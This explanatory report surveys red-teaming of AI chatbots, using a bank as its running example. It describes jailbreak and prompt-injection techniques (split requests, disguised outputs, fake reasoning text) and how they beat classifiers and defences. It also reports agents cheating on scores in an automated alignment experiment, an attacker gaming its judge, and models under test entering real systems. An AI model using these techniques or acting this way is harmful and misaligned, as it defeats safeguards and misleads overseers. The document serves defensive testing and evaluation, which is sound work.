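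No single text variation in the automated test got answers to all ten questions, which the researchers took as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks. In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours attacking it. Four participants got through all eight questions, all in the last two days. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a borderline universal one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

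Anthropic reasonably argues that breaking the demo was easier than a real attack would be. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them in real use. Still, the low success rate in the automated test did not rule out the kind of attack the classifiers were mainly meant to stop.

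### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the first generation. Some attackers broke a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless separately. Others disguised the reply so that it made sense only alongside the request, which the output classifier had no access to. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply together with the request. To save compute, they put a classifier that needs less of it in front and passed on only suspicious conversations.

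In the final version, the first stage is a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on a language model, and the two classifiers' scores together determine whether to stop the reply.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version with eight questions. They counted a vulnerability as serious when a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answers.

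| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost relative to first generation | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The evidence that the system now needs much less extra computation is convincing. Anthropic puts the final version's overhead at about 1%. The improvement in security is less certain. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, but the 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 0.028, which includes the first generation's rate of 0.019. Even this interval assumes that the attempts were independent, when people refine one idea over many attempts. The versions also guarded different models, and the researchers changed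 the questions and the payment rules along the way.

In the 2026 paper's comparison, the refusal rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by about a third. Anthropic says that it fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, which tested different classifiers on different traffic. A rate of 0.05% is low. At the bank, it would mean 50 wrong refusals a day, or about two for each successful attack prevented if the filter were equally effective there.

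Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions. This result depends partly on who the testers were. Participants in the paid program didn't find such an attack on the two-stage version either, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has also found universal jailbreaks in every system it has examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But for some types of request, breaking one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort as breaking the other. Better safeguards can evidently make attacks much harder without making them impossible.

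### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues automated more of the work in an experiment that was part of an Anthropic research program. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods, wrote the code and tested the results. The agents tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

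For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents then received scores on three to five benchmarks. Each score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model improved from 0.40 to 0.85, for example, the method closed 75% of the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any fraction is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 53%. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

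The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. For all ten, the highest-scoring methods also beat the original models on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and did better than the original models in almost all of the simulated conversations in which another program tried to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others, which supports testing a fix on several kinds of attack.

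The agents reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. Anthropic reports that they closed 85% of the gap for deception. For sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% to 29% in the runs that the researchers used to test its components. The paper's original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later version drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

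The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, the best human idea scored 20%. Chen and colleagues say the comparison isn't direct, because each person had up to eight hours to develop a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the AI's score was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the winner's quality. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so any AI method that did both would have won.

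The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%) and excluded those cases. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan. The reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

The capability check in the main experiment didn't measure over-refusal, so a model could have become safer partly by refusing more harmless requests. The researchers added an over-refusal check when they moved to larger models. In one of these tests, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But they chose the winning method with the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, so this score is weaker evidence than the results on unseen benchmarks.

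### When one company sells the test and the fix

Several companies sell both red-teaming and products to fix the problems it finds. Enkrypt AI's *Automated Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2025) advertises a risk report that recommends better instructions, guardrails or safety training. The company also sells guardrails and training data, and claims that its guardrails ensure detected risks "are removed". The post gives no test results to support this claim, which is a strong one given that one configuration of NVIDIA's guardrails stopped no attacks in the DeepSeek-R1 experiment.

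The software company Red Hat has bought Chatterbox Labs, whose products include guardrails and "independent quantitative risk metrics" for language models. The metrics now come from a company that sells an AI platform and guardrails for it, though they may be independent of the companies that develop the models.

The vendor of a combined product already has the transcripts of the failures, so it can produce a fix faster than a company that has to start from a report. But the vendor profits if the first test finds many problems and the second finds few. Even an honest vendor may use the same collection of attacks to build the guardrail and to test it, which would produce the 1% in the bank's invented table rather than the 21%. Anthropic and OpenAI have a similar conflict of interest when they publish results for their own safeguards, although Anthropic's cash prizes gave outsiders a reason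 to prove it wrong.

Stuart Battersby, a co-founder of Chatterbox Labs, says in Red Hat's announcement that the company can now bring its metrics to the open-source community. If it does, customers could inspect how the metrics work. A bank that buys the test and the fix from one vendor can also ask someone else to choose the attacks for the retest, and can measure how often the system wrongly refuses requests from the bank's own customers.

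## How do human red teams compare with automated testing and mitigation?

After the bank applies an automatic fix to its chatbot, it must decide whether software, people or both should attack the new version. Software can make thousands of attempts overnight, while expert testers can cost more than $100 an hour. But people sometimes succeed where software has failed, as a few did in the public test of Anthropic's classifiers.

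Two comparisons from 2025 favor opposite sides, but they can both be correct because the researchers counted different things. People beat software by 100% to 69% in one, while software beat people by 69.5% to 47.6% in the other.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences add protective instructions, train the model on known attacks, filter its inputs or outputs, or rely on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing with a static set of attacks or an attack program that wasn't adapted to the defence.

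When Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks instead, most of the defences failed in more than 90% of test cases. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, failed in 2% of cases against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo but in 96% against an adaptive search.

This is a warning about automatic mitigation, because software produced several of these defences from lists of known attacks. One program optimised a protective prompt against such a list, but an attacking model that learned from its own failed attempts still succeeded on 98% of harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues say training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise to new ones. In image recognition, successful training used attacks that kept changing along with the model.

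The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences. The winner received $8,000, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200. The competition and the automated search shared 29 scenarios, each of which combined a task, an attack goal, a model and a defence. The people collectively succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario.

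### A crowd counted as one attacker

"Collectively" means the researchers counted a scenario as broken if any participant broke it. A crowd can therefore score 100% even if most members rarely succeed. For example, if 100 people attack one scenario and each independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

Individuals did much worse. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75% of the scenarios, about two more than the search, and the search beat the other two people.

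The search also ran only once per scenario, while a crowd is more like many runs with different starting points. If every run had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, three independent runs would have a 97% chance of at least one success. But if the nine unbroken scenarios were too hard for the search, more runs wouldn't help. Nasr and colleagues suspect that extra runs would help considerably, because results varied a lot between runs.

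They give further reasons against a simple comparison. Participants ranged from experts to beginners, and some may have submitted spam, so an average would understate what a skilled person can do. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. An attempt takes a person far more time than it takes a program, so the number of attempts before the first success doesn't show which was faster or cheaper.

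Some conditions favoured the automated search. Against filters, it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, while the participants didn't know whether a defence was present. The participants, counted collectively, still needed fewer queries than the search.

The competition shows convincingly that one automated search missed weaknesses in the defences. It doesn't show that a tester the bank hires will outperform software. Two of the researchers are from HackAPrompt, which organises red-teaming competitions, so they have an interest in showing that competitions work.

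### People who chose to automate

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. In a typical challenge, the user tries to make a protected model reveal hidden text called a flag.

The researchers counted each pairing of a user with a challenge as a success if the user eventually solved the challenge. The success rate was 69.5% when users used automation and 47.6% when they worked only by hand. The automated cases include some in which users also made attempts by hand. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for automation alone.

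Users chose their own method, so the two groups may differ in more than their use of automation. Someone who can write an attack program is probably more skilled than the average visitor. In a hypothetical example, experts solve 80% of challenges and beginners 40%, whichever method they use. If all the experts automate and all the beginners work by hand, automation will seem to double the success rate even though it has no effect.

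Automated sessions also involved far more attempts, averaging 472.5 compared with 8 for manual sessions. The researchers' sorting method adds to this imbalance, because they initially labelled any session with 10 or fewer requests as manual and any with more than 1,000 as automated. A visitor who sent three messages and left was therefore counted as manual, which lowered the manual success rate.

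The choice of challenge matters too, since people have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve in two minutes. Mulla and colleagues warn that this may exaggerate automation's advantage on hard challenges. But it doesn't seem to explain the overall gap, because the average manual success rate is still about 48% if we weight each challenge by the number of users who automated it. Differences in skill and persistence are more likely explanations, along with a real benefit from automation.

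Flag challenges also suit software because a program can keep trying until it obtains the right text. One automated session succeeded only on its 614th attempt, and few people would have continued that long by hand. A program that detects when a chatbot has given a grieving customer cruel advice would be much harder to write.

The researchers recommend that people devise a strategy and then use software to explore it. It is unclear from their data whether this works best. Hybrid approaches did worse than pure automation, but this may be because people combined methods mainly on challenges where their first method had failed. All of the researchers work at Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and sells automated red-teaming, so the company benefits if customers believe automation works better.

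### How both results can be true

The two studies differ in who counted as an attacker, what they attacked and how much they could try.

| | Competition and search | Crucible |
|---|---|---|
| Human attacker | All participants together | One user at a time |
| Automated attacker | One search program, run once | Programs that users chose, sometimes alongside manual attempts |
| Task | Planting instructions for an AI agent | Mostly extracting hidden text |
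| Budget | Up to 800 queries for the search, no equal limit for people | Whatever each user chose |
| Success rate for people | 100% | 47.6% |
| Success rate for automation | 69% | 69.5% |

The gap on Crucible almost disappears if we compare groups there too. People working by hand collectively solved 28 of the 30 challenges (93%), and people using automation collectively solved 29 (97%). This comparison isn't fair either, because many more people worked by hand. But it shows that much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from measuring a group in one and individuals in the other.

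*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), an older study by Nathaniel Li and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, reported that people succeeded on more than 70% of harmful requests. The reported success rates of automated attacks against the same defences were in single digits. This comparison had a similar problem, because the people could hold a conversation while the automated attacks had to succeed with a single message. The study showed that single-message tests missed serious weaknesses, but not how much of the difference came from human skill. Automated attackers can now hold conversations too.

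### A few people find the best attacks

Public competitions have since collected far more human attacks on AI agents. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou describes a 2025 competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The summary of his talk gives an attack success rate of 100%, but also a policy violation rate of one chat in 25, or 4%. Both figures can be right only if the 100% measures whether an attack eventually succeeded and the 4% measures the share of individual chats that produced a violation.

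Gray Swan held another competition in late 2025, in which participants planted instructions in material that agents read. To win, they had to make the agent take a harmful action and usually also hide it from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, with $40,000 in prizes. About 3% of attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models now have successors.

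A few skilled people had a large influence on these results. The researchers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models, and four of these groups each came from a single participant. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A competition therefore has a good chance of attracting someone this skilled, while the bank may not find such a person if it hires two testers.

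The number of successful attacks on each model also rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks when the competition ended. If people attack the bank's chatbot for a week and then stop finding failures, the chatbot may be secure, or the testers may need more time or a new idea.

### A trained attacker in 2026

Automated attackers have improved since these competitions. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained against many defending models, which also learned from each round. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production models.

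The researchers took scenarios from Gray Swan's late-2025 competition, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. OpenAI says GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Among these studies, this comes closest to a direct comparison between people and a current automated attacker, because both attacked the same target in the same scenarios.

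GPT-Red and the human participants had different budgets. GPT-Red could test each draft on the target and revise it before submitting a final version. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and did much better when it could test its drafts. The 13% figure for people may also come from replaying saved attacks, some of which participants had written for other models. If so, it understates what people could do if they were targeting GPT-5.1.

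Wallace and colleagues say the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is generally better than people. GPT-Red had less training on images, conversations over several turns and jailbreaks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that human attackers were often more successful than automated ones, but after GPT-Red, the bank shouldn't assume this still holds for planted instructions. In another test, which had ten tasks involving data theft, GPT-Red kept finding new successful attacks after GPT-5.5 had stalled.

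OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model fell below 4%. All of the saved human attacks failed, although the automatic judge wrongly counted one as a success until a person checked it. This is good evidence that the training helped, but replaying saved attacks doesn't show whether people attacking GPT-5.6 directly would find new attacks that work.

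Human and automated fixes are also hard to compare, because the AI agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment had far more attempts than the people did.

### Who decides what to test?

Success rates leave out some of the most useful work that people do, such as choosing what to test. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's red team, which has worked on more than 100 products, makes that choice. The team starts with the harm that could occur and works backwards to the attacks that might cause it. The same model is riskier when it summarises patient records than when it helps with fiction. A test can also waste time, for example by hiding a request in an encoding that a small model can't read.

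Current agents can make some of these choices. Dreadnode's agent selects attacks, and GPT-Red could choose which of the ten data-theft tasks to attack next, but people chose the goals in both cases.

The wording of instructions also affects what automated testing finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the attacking model and its method fixed and changed only the instructions. They adapted instructions from five real exercises to three types of harm, each at three levels of detail, and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the harm led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined the harm.

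An automated test depends on human choices even when nobody intervenes during the run. A higher success rate doesn't mean the instructions target a more important risk. A model could suggest risks for the bank to test, but the bank would still have to decide which losses it can't accept.

### Expertise and cultural judgement

Microsoft's team found that language models could judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science. The team therefore asked specialists to assess replies that neither its members nor a model could evaluate.

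Microsoft published this account in January 2025, and the gap has since narrowed in at least one field. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* describes an AI agent that came second in a security test and beat 90% of the human participants. Judging by those figures, only about ten people took part, and they were testing a computer network, not a generative AI model. Even so, the bank can no longer assume that a human specialist has more expertise in hacking than an agent.

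Knowledge of the bank itself is harder to replace. Suppose the chatbot explains how to change the phone number on an account. The bank's fraud team may know that criminals use this step to take over accounts, and that one branch has a weak check. A model can't properly judge how dangerous the reply is unless someone gives it this information.

The evidence on cultural judgement is less direct. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Although their later training was only in English, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. Software that translates English probes can therefore find some of the failures in other languages. But a translated probe still reflects an English speaker's idea of harm. A remark about religion or caste might seem harmless in one country and be a serious insult in another. Bullwinkel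 and colleagues recommend that people from different backgrounds help design such tests.

More fluent models don't necessarily solve this problem. Alloula and colleagues' tests of judges suggest that a model may write perfect Hindi and still apply the standard of harm it learned in training.

### Recognising a harm nobody has listed

People can also notice harms that no test covers. Microsoft's team wondered whether a persuasive model could run a phone scam, so it built a working demonstration by connecting one to speech software. The team also talks to chatbots while posing as someone who is grieving or considering self-harm. Such a user isn't attacking the chatbot, and whether a reply is harmful may depend on its tone.

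Training an attacker like GPT-Red requires a goal and a way to check whether an attack achieved it. GPT-Red can find a new way to steal data, but it isn't trained to find a kind of harm that nobody has described. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

People and software can also discover the same technique. GPT-Red learned to write text disguised as the target's own reasoning, a technique that Wallace and colleagues considered novel when they found it. Participants in the late-2025 competition also used it, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

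Automated tools can search more widely if their developers reward variety. *AutoPI* (2026) compares two searches for prompt injections. One built on attacks that had already worked, with a success rate of 45.5%. The other tried new approaches and had a lower success rate, 40.0%, but found more than three times as many distinct vulnerabilities. If the bank chose a tool by success rate alone, it would pick the one that found fewer distinct vulnerabilities.

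A current model could also read the bank's transcripts without a specific goal and flag anything odd. It might well have flagged the chatbot's mention of a joint account holder's private overdraft. None of these studies tested this, so the bank would have to compare what the model flags with what its own staff notice in the same transcripts.

### What human testing costs

*Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, hired seven experts for a total of 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. The experts submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model. That is about $139 an hour, or $52 for each strategy that worked.

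This may be a reasonable price for finding new attacks, but not for repeating old ones. Suppose the bank has 50 cells in its heat map and wants 1,000 attempts in each after every update. At the experts' pace of about 20 attempts an hour, this would take 2,500 hours and cost almost $350,000 per update.

The bank would also have to pay people to judge the results. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a public exercise in which judges worked all weekend to review every report by hand. CSET says organisations that automate their tests will probably still need specialists, because what counts as a failure is often subjective.

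Human tests tend to cover little because of their cost. The seven experts attacked 42 combinations of a user's task and an attack goal. The study recorded zero human successes for three other combinations that the experts didn't attack, and a reader could mistake that zero for evidence of safety.

Human success rates are also inconsistent. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, people attacked the same scenario with and without a filter called PromptGuard. The success rate was higher with the filter on five of the six models tested. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the filter and 23.8% with it. The filter probably didn't make attacks easier. The two challenges may have attracted people of different skill, or participants may have learned from one challenge and applied it in the other. Comparing human success rates before and after a fix is therefore an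 unreliable way for the bank to measure a small improvement.

Prizes can also distort the results. This competition gave higher scores to shorter attacks, so participants had less reason to try long ones. One very active person can skew a dataset too. On Crucible, a single user made about 18% of all attempts.

Finally, red-teaming can harm the people who do it. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that testers may see a lot of disturbing material, and say testers need to be able to stop and have access to mental health support. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026), in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, still consider it an unsolved problem to protect testers while expanding red-teaming. Software can reduce how much people have to read, but if it passes on only the worst or most ambiguous replies, each hour of the remaining work may be more distressing.

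### Dividing the work

The evidence supports giving people and software different jobs. At the bank, staff who know its customers and its fraud problems should decide which harms matter, and people should explore the chatbot before anyone writes a fixed list of tests. When they find a problem like the overdraft leak, software can try hundreds of variations and repeat the test on every new version of the chatbot.

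After a fix, the bank should use an adaptive automated attacker first, because it may find the easier failures at a lower cost than human testers. Skilled people can then concentrate on the failures it missed. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers how the defence works, so that they don't spend expensive hours working it out. This also gives the bank a better idea of what a well-informed thief could do.

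People should also check the attacks that the software counts as successful. One of Nasr and colleagues' automated attackers learned to get high scores by repeating a piece of text many times. This made the target more likely to repeat the text but revealed little about the defence. A person reading the transcripts could see this quickly.

Some developers already combine these methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection uses Gray Swan's automated attacker, its recurring public competitions and its bug bounty, which pays people for the failures they report. These three sources of evidence aren't fully independent, since Gray Swan runs them all. NIST also supports competitions, because fixed benchmarks don't adapt as real attackers do.

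To decide how much to spend on each, the bank could give people and software the same 20 attack goals, the same version of the chatbot and $5,000 each. The budget should include salaries, model fees and the time needed to set up the software. These results are invented:

| Who reached the goal | Number of goals |
|---|---|
| Both people and software | 9 |
| Software only | 5 |
| People only | 3 |
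| Neither | 3 |

Software found 14 of the test's 17 weaknesses and the human testers found 12, so the bank would miss 3 if it used only software. The human testers were probably worth the $5,000 if one of those three reveals customers' records, but the bank could reasonably save the money if they only make the chatbot swear.

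## How should an organisation run the tests and report them?

The bank has to organise its tests so that someone else could repeat them and understand the results. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (20 October 2026) splits a test of a model, application or agent into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation.

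### From planning to retest

NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase when a draft went out for public comment in July. In the planning phase, the organisation sets objectives, picks people with the right mix of skills, and agrees on rules of engagement (what testers may do). The bank would write its threat models at this point and forbid testers to touch real accounts.

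During reconnaissance, testers find out what they can about the target's design and defences. For example, the way a chatbot refuses a request can reveal which family of models it belongs to. Working from outside shows how much an attacker could learn, even though the bank's own staff could look this up. The testers then map every point where an attacker can reach or influence the system. For the bank, this includes the chat window and the documents that customers upload.

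The attacks come next, followed by the persistence phase, which checks whether a successful attack outlasts the conversation, for instance by corrupting an agent's memory. If the bank's chatbot remembers customers between visits, an instruction planted in a document in March might still work in April. A scan that starts a new conversation for every attempt would miss this.

Testers then assess how much data the attack exposed and how far the damage could spread. They report measures such as the attack success rate, the judge's false positive rate, and the chance of at least one success in k tries. In the last phase, the team pairs each confirmed attack with a way to detect it in live use and adds the attack to the automatic tests that run on later versions.

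OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, from a separate OWASP project, describes a similar cycle that ends with a retest after the fix. It also recommends checking that each control works under normal conditions before attacking it. Otherwise, if the bank's filter lets an account number through, the testers can't tell whether the attack beat the filter or the filter never worked.

Under this approach, a test fails if the organisation can't accept the severity of the harm given how likely the attack is. The guidance warns against dismissing a severe failure only because it was rare in the test. This is sensible advice from practitioners, but neither OWASP project offers evidence that teams who follow its steps find more failures than teams who don't.

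### Which changes call for a new test?

OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live system. If the bank changes any of these in its live chatbot, its old test results are for a version that customers no longer use.

| Change | What could go wrong at the bank | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's update makes some requests easier to disguise | All probes, ordinary requests, and the judge's accuracy on the new replies |
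| Instructions | A new sentence about joint accounts encourages the chatbot to reveal more | Probes for leaked records, and ordinary requests |
| Tools | A new transfer tool lets planted instructions move money | The tool's own access checks, then attacks through the chatbot |
| Data | A new document collection includes letters to other customers | Who can retrieve which documents, and planted instructions |
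| Guardrails | A stricter filter blocks questions about fees | Held-back attacks, and ordinary requests |

The bank can test some of these parts without the model. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing a tool by sending requests directly to the layer that controls access. This would catch a lookup tool that never checks who is logged in. Rules that exist only in the chatbot's instructions don't count as access control.

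To test data access, testers can log in as different users and search the document index directly. The index fails if it returns another customer's letter, even if the model does not repeat the letter's contents. To test planted instructions, they should put a document through the real upload process, confirm that the chatbot retrieves it, and only then check whether the chatbot follows the instructions. Otherwise, they could record a pass when the chatbot never retrieved the document. They should also check that deleting a document removes it from the index and from any temporary copies.

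The bank should sometimes repeat the tests even when the system hasn't changed, because attackers will have learned new techniques. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has separate sections on red-teaming before and after release. A full exercise after every edited sentence would cost too much, so the bank could run a small set of probes after each edit and bring human testers back for a new model or tool.

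### Keeping an agent inside the test

Testing an agent is more dangerous than testing a text-only chatbot, because the agent may be able to take the forbidden action that the tester is trying to provoke. When a scan gets a chatbot to write something forbidden, the result is usually just a bad reply in a log file.

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models under test had entered real organisations' systems. The models were undergoing cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can hack, so breaking into computers was part of the task. Ordinary probe scans don't give the model that kind of task, and the disclosures don't suggest that running garak on a chatbot is likely to end in a break-in.

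An agent can reach real systems during a test if a supposedly closed network still has a route to the internet, or if the address of a made-up target belongs to a real company. It may then treat those systems as part of the exercise. Telling the agent to stay inside the test isn't enough, so testers should block outside connections in the network itself and try to get past the block themselves before the run starts. They should also use passwords that work only in the test, and have someone watch the run who can stop it. OWASP AI Exchange adds that testers should check whether an agent under attack can alter its own logs, because they would need those logs to reconstruct what it did.

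The bank needs some of these precautions once its chatbot can transfer money. It needs fake accounts that it can reset, and it should check what else the chatbot's tools connect to, because a transfer from a fake account might still send a confirmation to a real customer's phone.

Containment makes the test less like the live system, which the bank is supposed to copy as closely as possible. The best compromise is probably to change only what the tools connect to and keep the model, instructions, permissions and filter the same. The report should list any remaining differences.

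### "Security theater"

A company can run a careful test and still tell outsiders almost nothing about it. Feffer, Sinha and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared six early red-teaming exercises on now-outdated systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2. They found that the exercises differed in almost everything that would affect the results.

The purposes of the red-teaming exercises ranged from investigating national security risks to looking for "harmful" behaviour in general. The attackers were handpicked experts, crowds or other language models. Crowds had little time, and some crowdworkers kept producing the same type of failure because it was easy, so harder attacks may have gone untested. Experts usually had more time and sometimes worked with a version of the model without its safety guardrails.

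Microsoft and OpenAI used early rounds to decide what to investigate next, while the other four exercises had a single round. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of failures. The developer released the full set of attacks from only one exercise, in which Ganguli and colleagues collected them from crowdworkers.

Feffer and Sinha conclude that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a display that reassures people without making them safer. They acknowledge that companies may use red-teaming well in private, and the public information they relied on couldn't show otherwise. Their criticism of public claims is more convincing. The bank could truthfully announce that it had red-teamed its chatbot whether two interns had spent an afternoon on it or five experts had spent a month, and its customers couldn't tell which.

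As a remedy, the researchers propose questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. Beforehand, the organisation should state which version it is testing, what safeguards are in place, what the threat model is, how much risk it would accept, and why it chose these testers. During the exercise, it should ask whether the testers' resources match a real attacker's. Afterwards, it should say who can see the report, why it withheld any details, who is responsible for the fixes, and how it will check that they work.

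The questions are more about organising an exercise than about the accuracy of its numbers. An organisation could answer most of them and still publish a failure rate without a margin of error.

### What a report must state

A useful report therefore has to answer these questions and include the measurements needed to interpret a rate. The left column below lists what the report must state, and the right column shows how the bank might report a test of its new filter. The test details and results are invented.

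| The report must state | The bank's report |
|---|---|
| Exact target version | The chatbot as of 12 October: dated model version, instructions (revision 31), account lookup, document upload and filter 2.0 |
| Threat model | A logged-in customer who wants other people's records, can use only the chat window, and makes up to ten attempts per goal |
| Prompts | One new prompt for each of 400 goals: 320 use techniques from the filter's training data and 80 use held-back techniques |
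| Attempts per goal | 10, or 4,000 in total. Leaks occurred in 24 attempts (0.6%) and on 12 goals (3%) |
| Judge and its error | A detector flagged 60 responses, and staff confirmed 24 leaks. Staff also read 300 of the 3,940 unflagged responses and found none, so the detector may have missed up to about 39 |
| Intervals | 1.3% to 4.7% of goals (95% interval), not counting leaks that the detector missed |
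| Held-out results | Leaks on 4 of 320 goals with familiar techniques (1.3%) and 8 of 80 with held-back techniques (10%) |
| Over-refusal | The chatbot wrongly refused 40 of 5,000 ordinary requests (0.8%), compared with 15 (0.3%) without the filter |
| Unresolved findings | The chatbot still reveals private overdrafts when it summarises joint-account forms. Nobody has tested attacks that run up the bank's costs |

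The bank's marketing department could use this report to claim that the chatbot resisted 99.4% of attacks. But the customer in the threat model has ten tries, and if he uses a technique missing from the filter's training data, he can expect to succeed on about one goal in ten. The overall figure of 3% also depends on the mix of prompts, and would have been about 5.6% with equal numbers of familiar and held-back techniques.

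The judge's error may matter even more. The detector could have missed more leaks than it found. If each missed leak concerned a different goal, the chatbot would have failed on almost 13% of goals. The bank's staff should read more of the unflagged responses before anyone relies on the interval.

If the bank has decided to release the chatbot only after 1,000 attempts without a confirmed leak, it can't release the chatbot with these results. If its engineers then restrict the lookup tool to the logged-in customer's records, the bank should test the tool's access checks directly and run the leak probes again.

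Organisations may be tempted to leave out the last row of the table because it lists what they haven't fixed or tested. OWASP AI Exchange says testers should treat gaps in coverage as findings. Each unresolved finding, such as the joint-account leak, should also have a named owner and a date for the next decision. Otherwise, it may appear again in the next report.

Publishing everything would help attackers, so the bank may need two versions of the report. Its engineers and risk managers need the prompts, the transcripts and the steps to reproduce each failure. A public version can leave these out but keep the number of attempts, the type of attacker, the error rates and a general description of the open problems. The bank should also say what it has withheld and why.

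### How 17 organisations tested their applications

Most published red-teaming tests models, and companies that build products with them have much less evidence to go on. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to collect evidence for these companies. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how the pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They came from Singapore and eight other places, and the applications covered ten industries, including banking and healthcare.

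Under the ground rules, every application had to be live or about to go live, and an outside organisation had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it. The AI Verify Foundation explains that applications add data sources and business systems to a model, and each addition can fail in its own way. Different applications also have to meet different standards; a hospital, for example, can tolerate fewer invented facts than an internal help desk.

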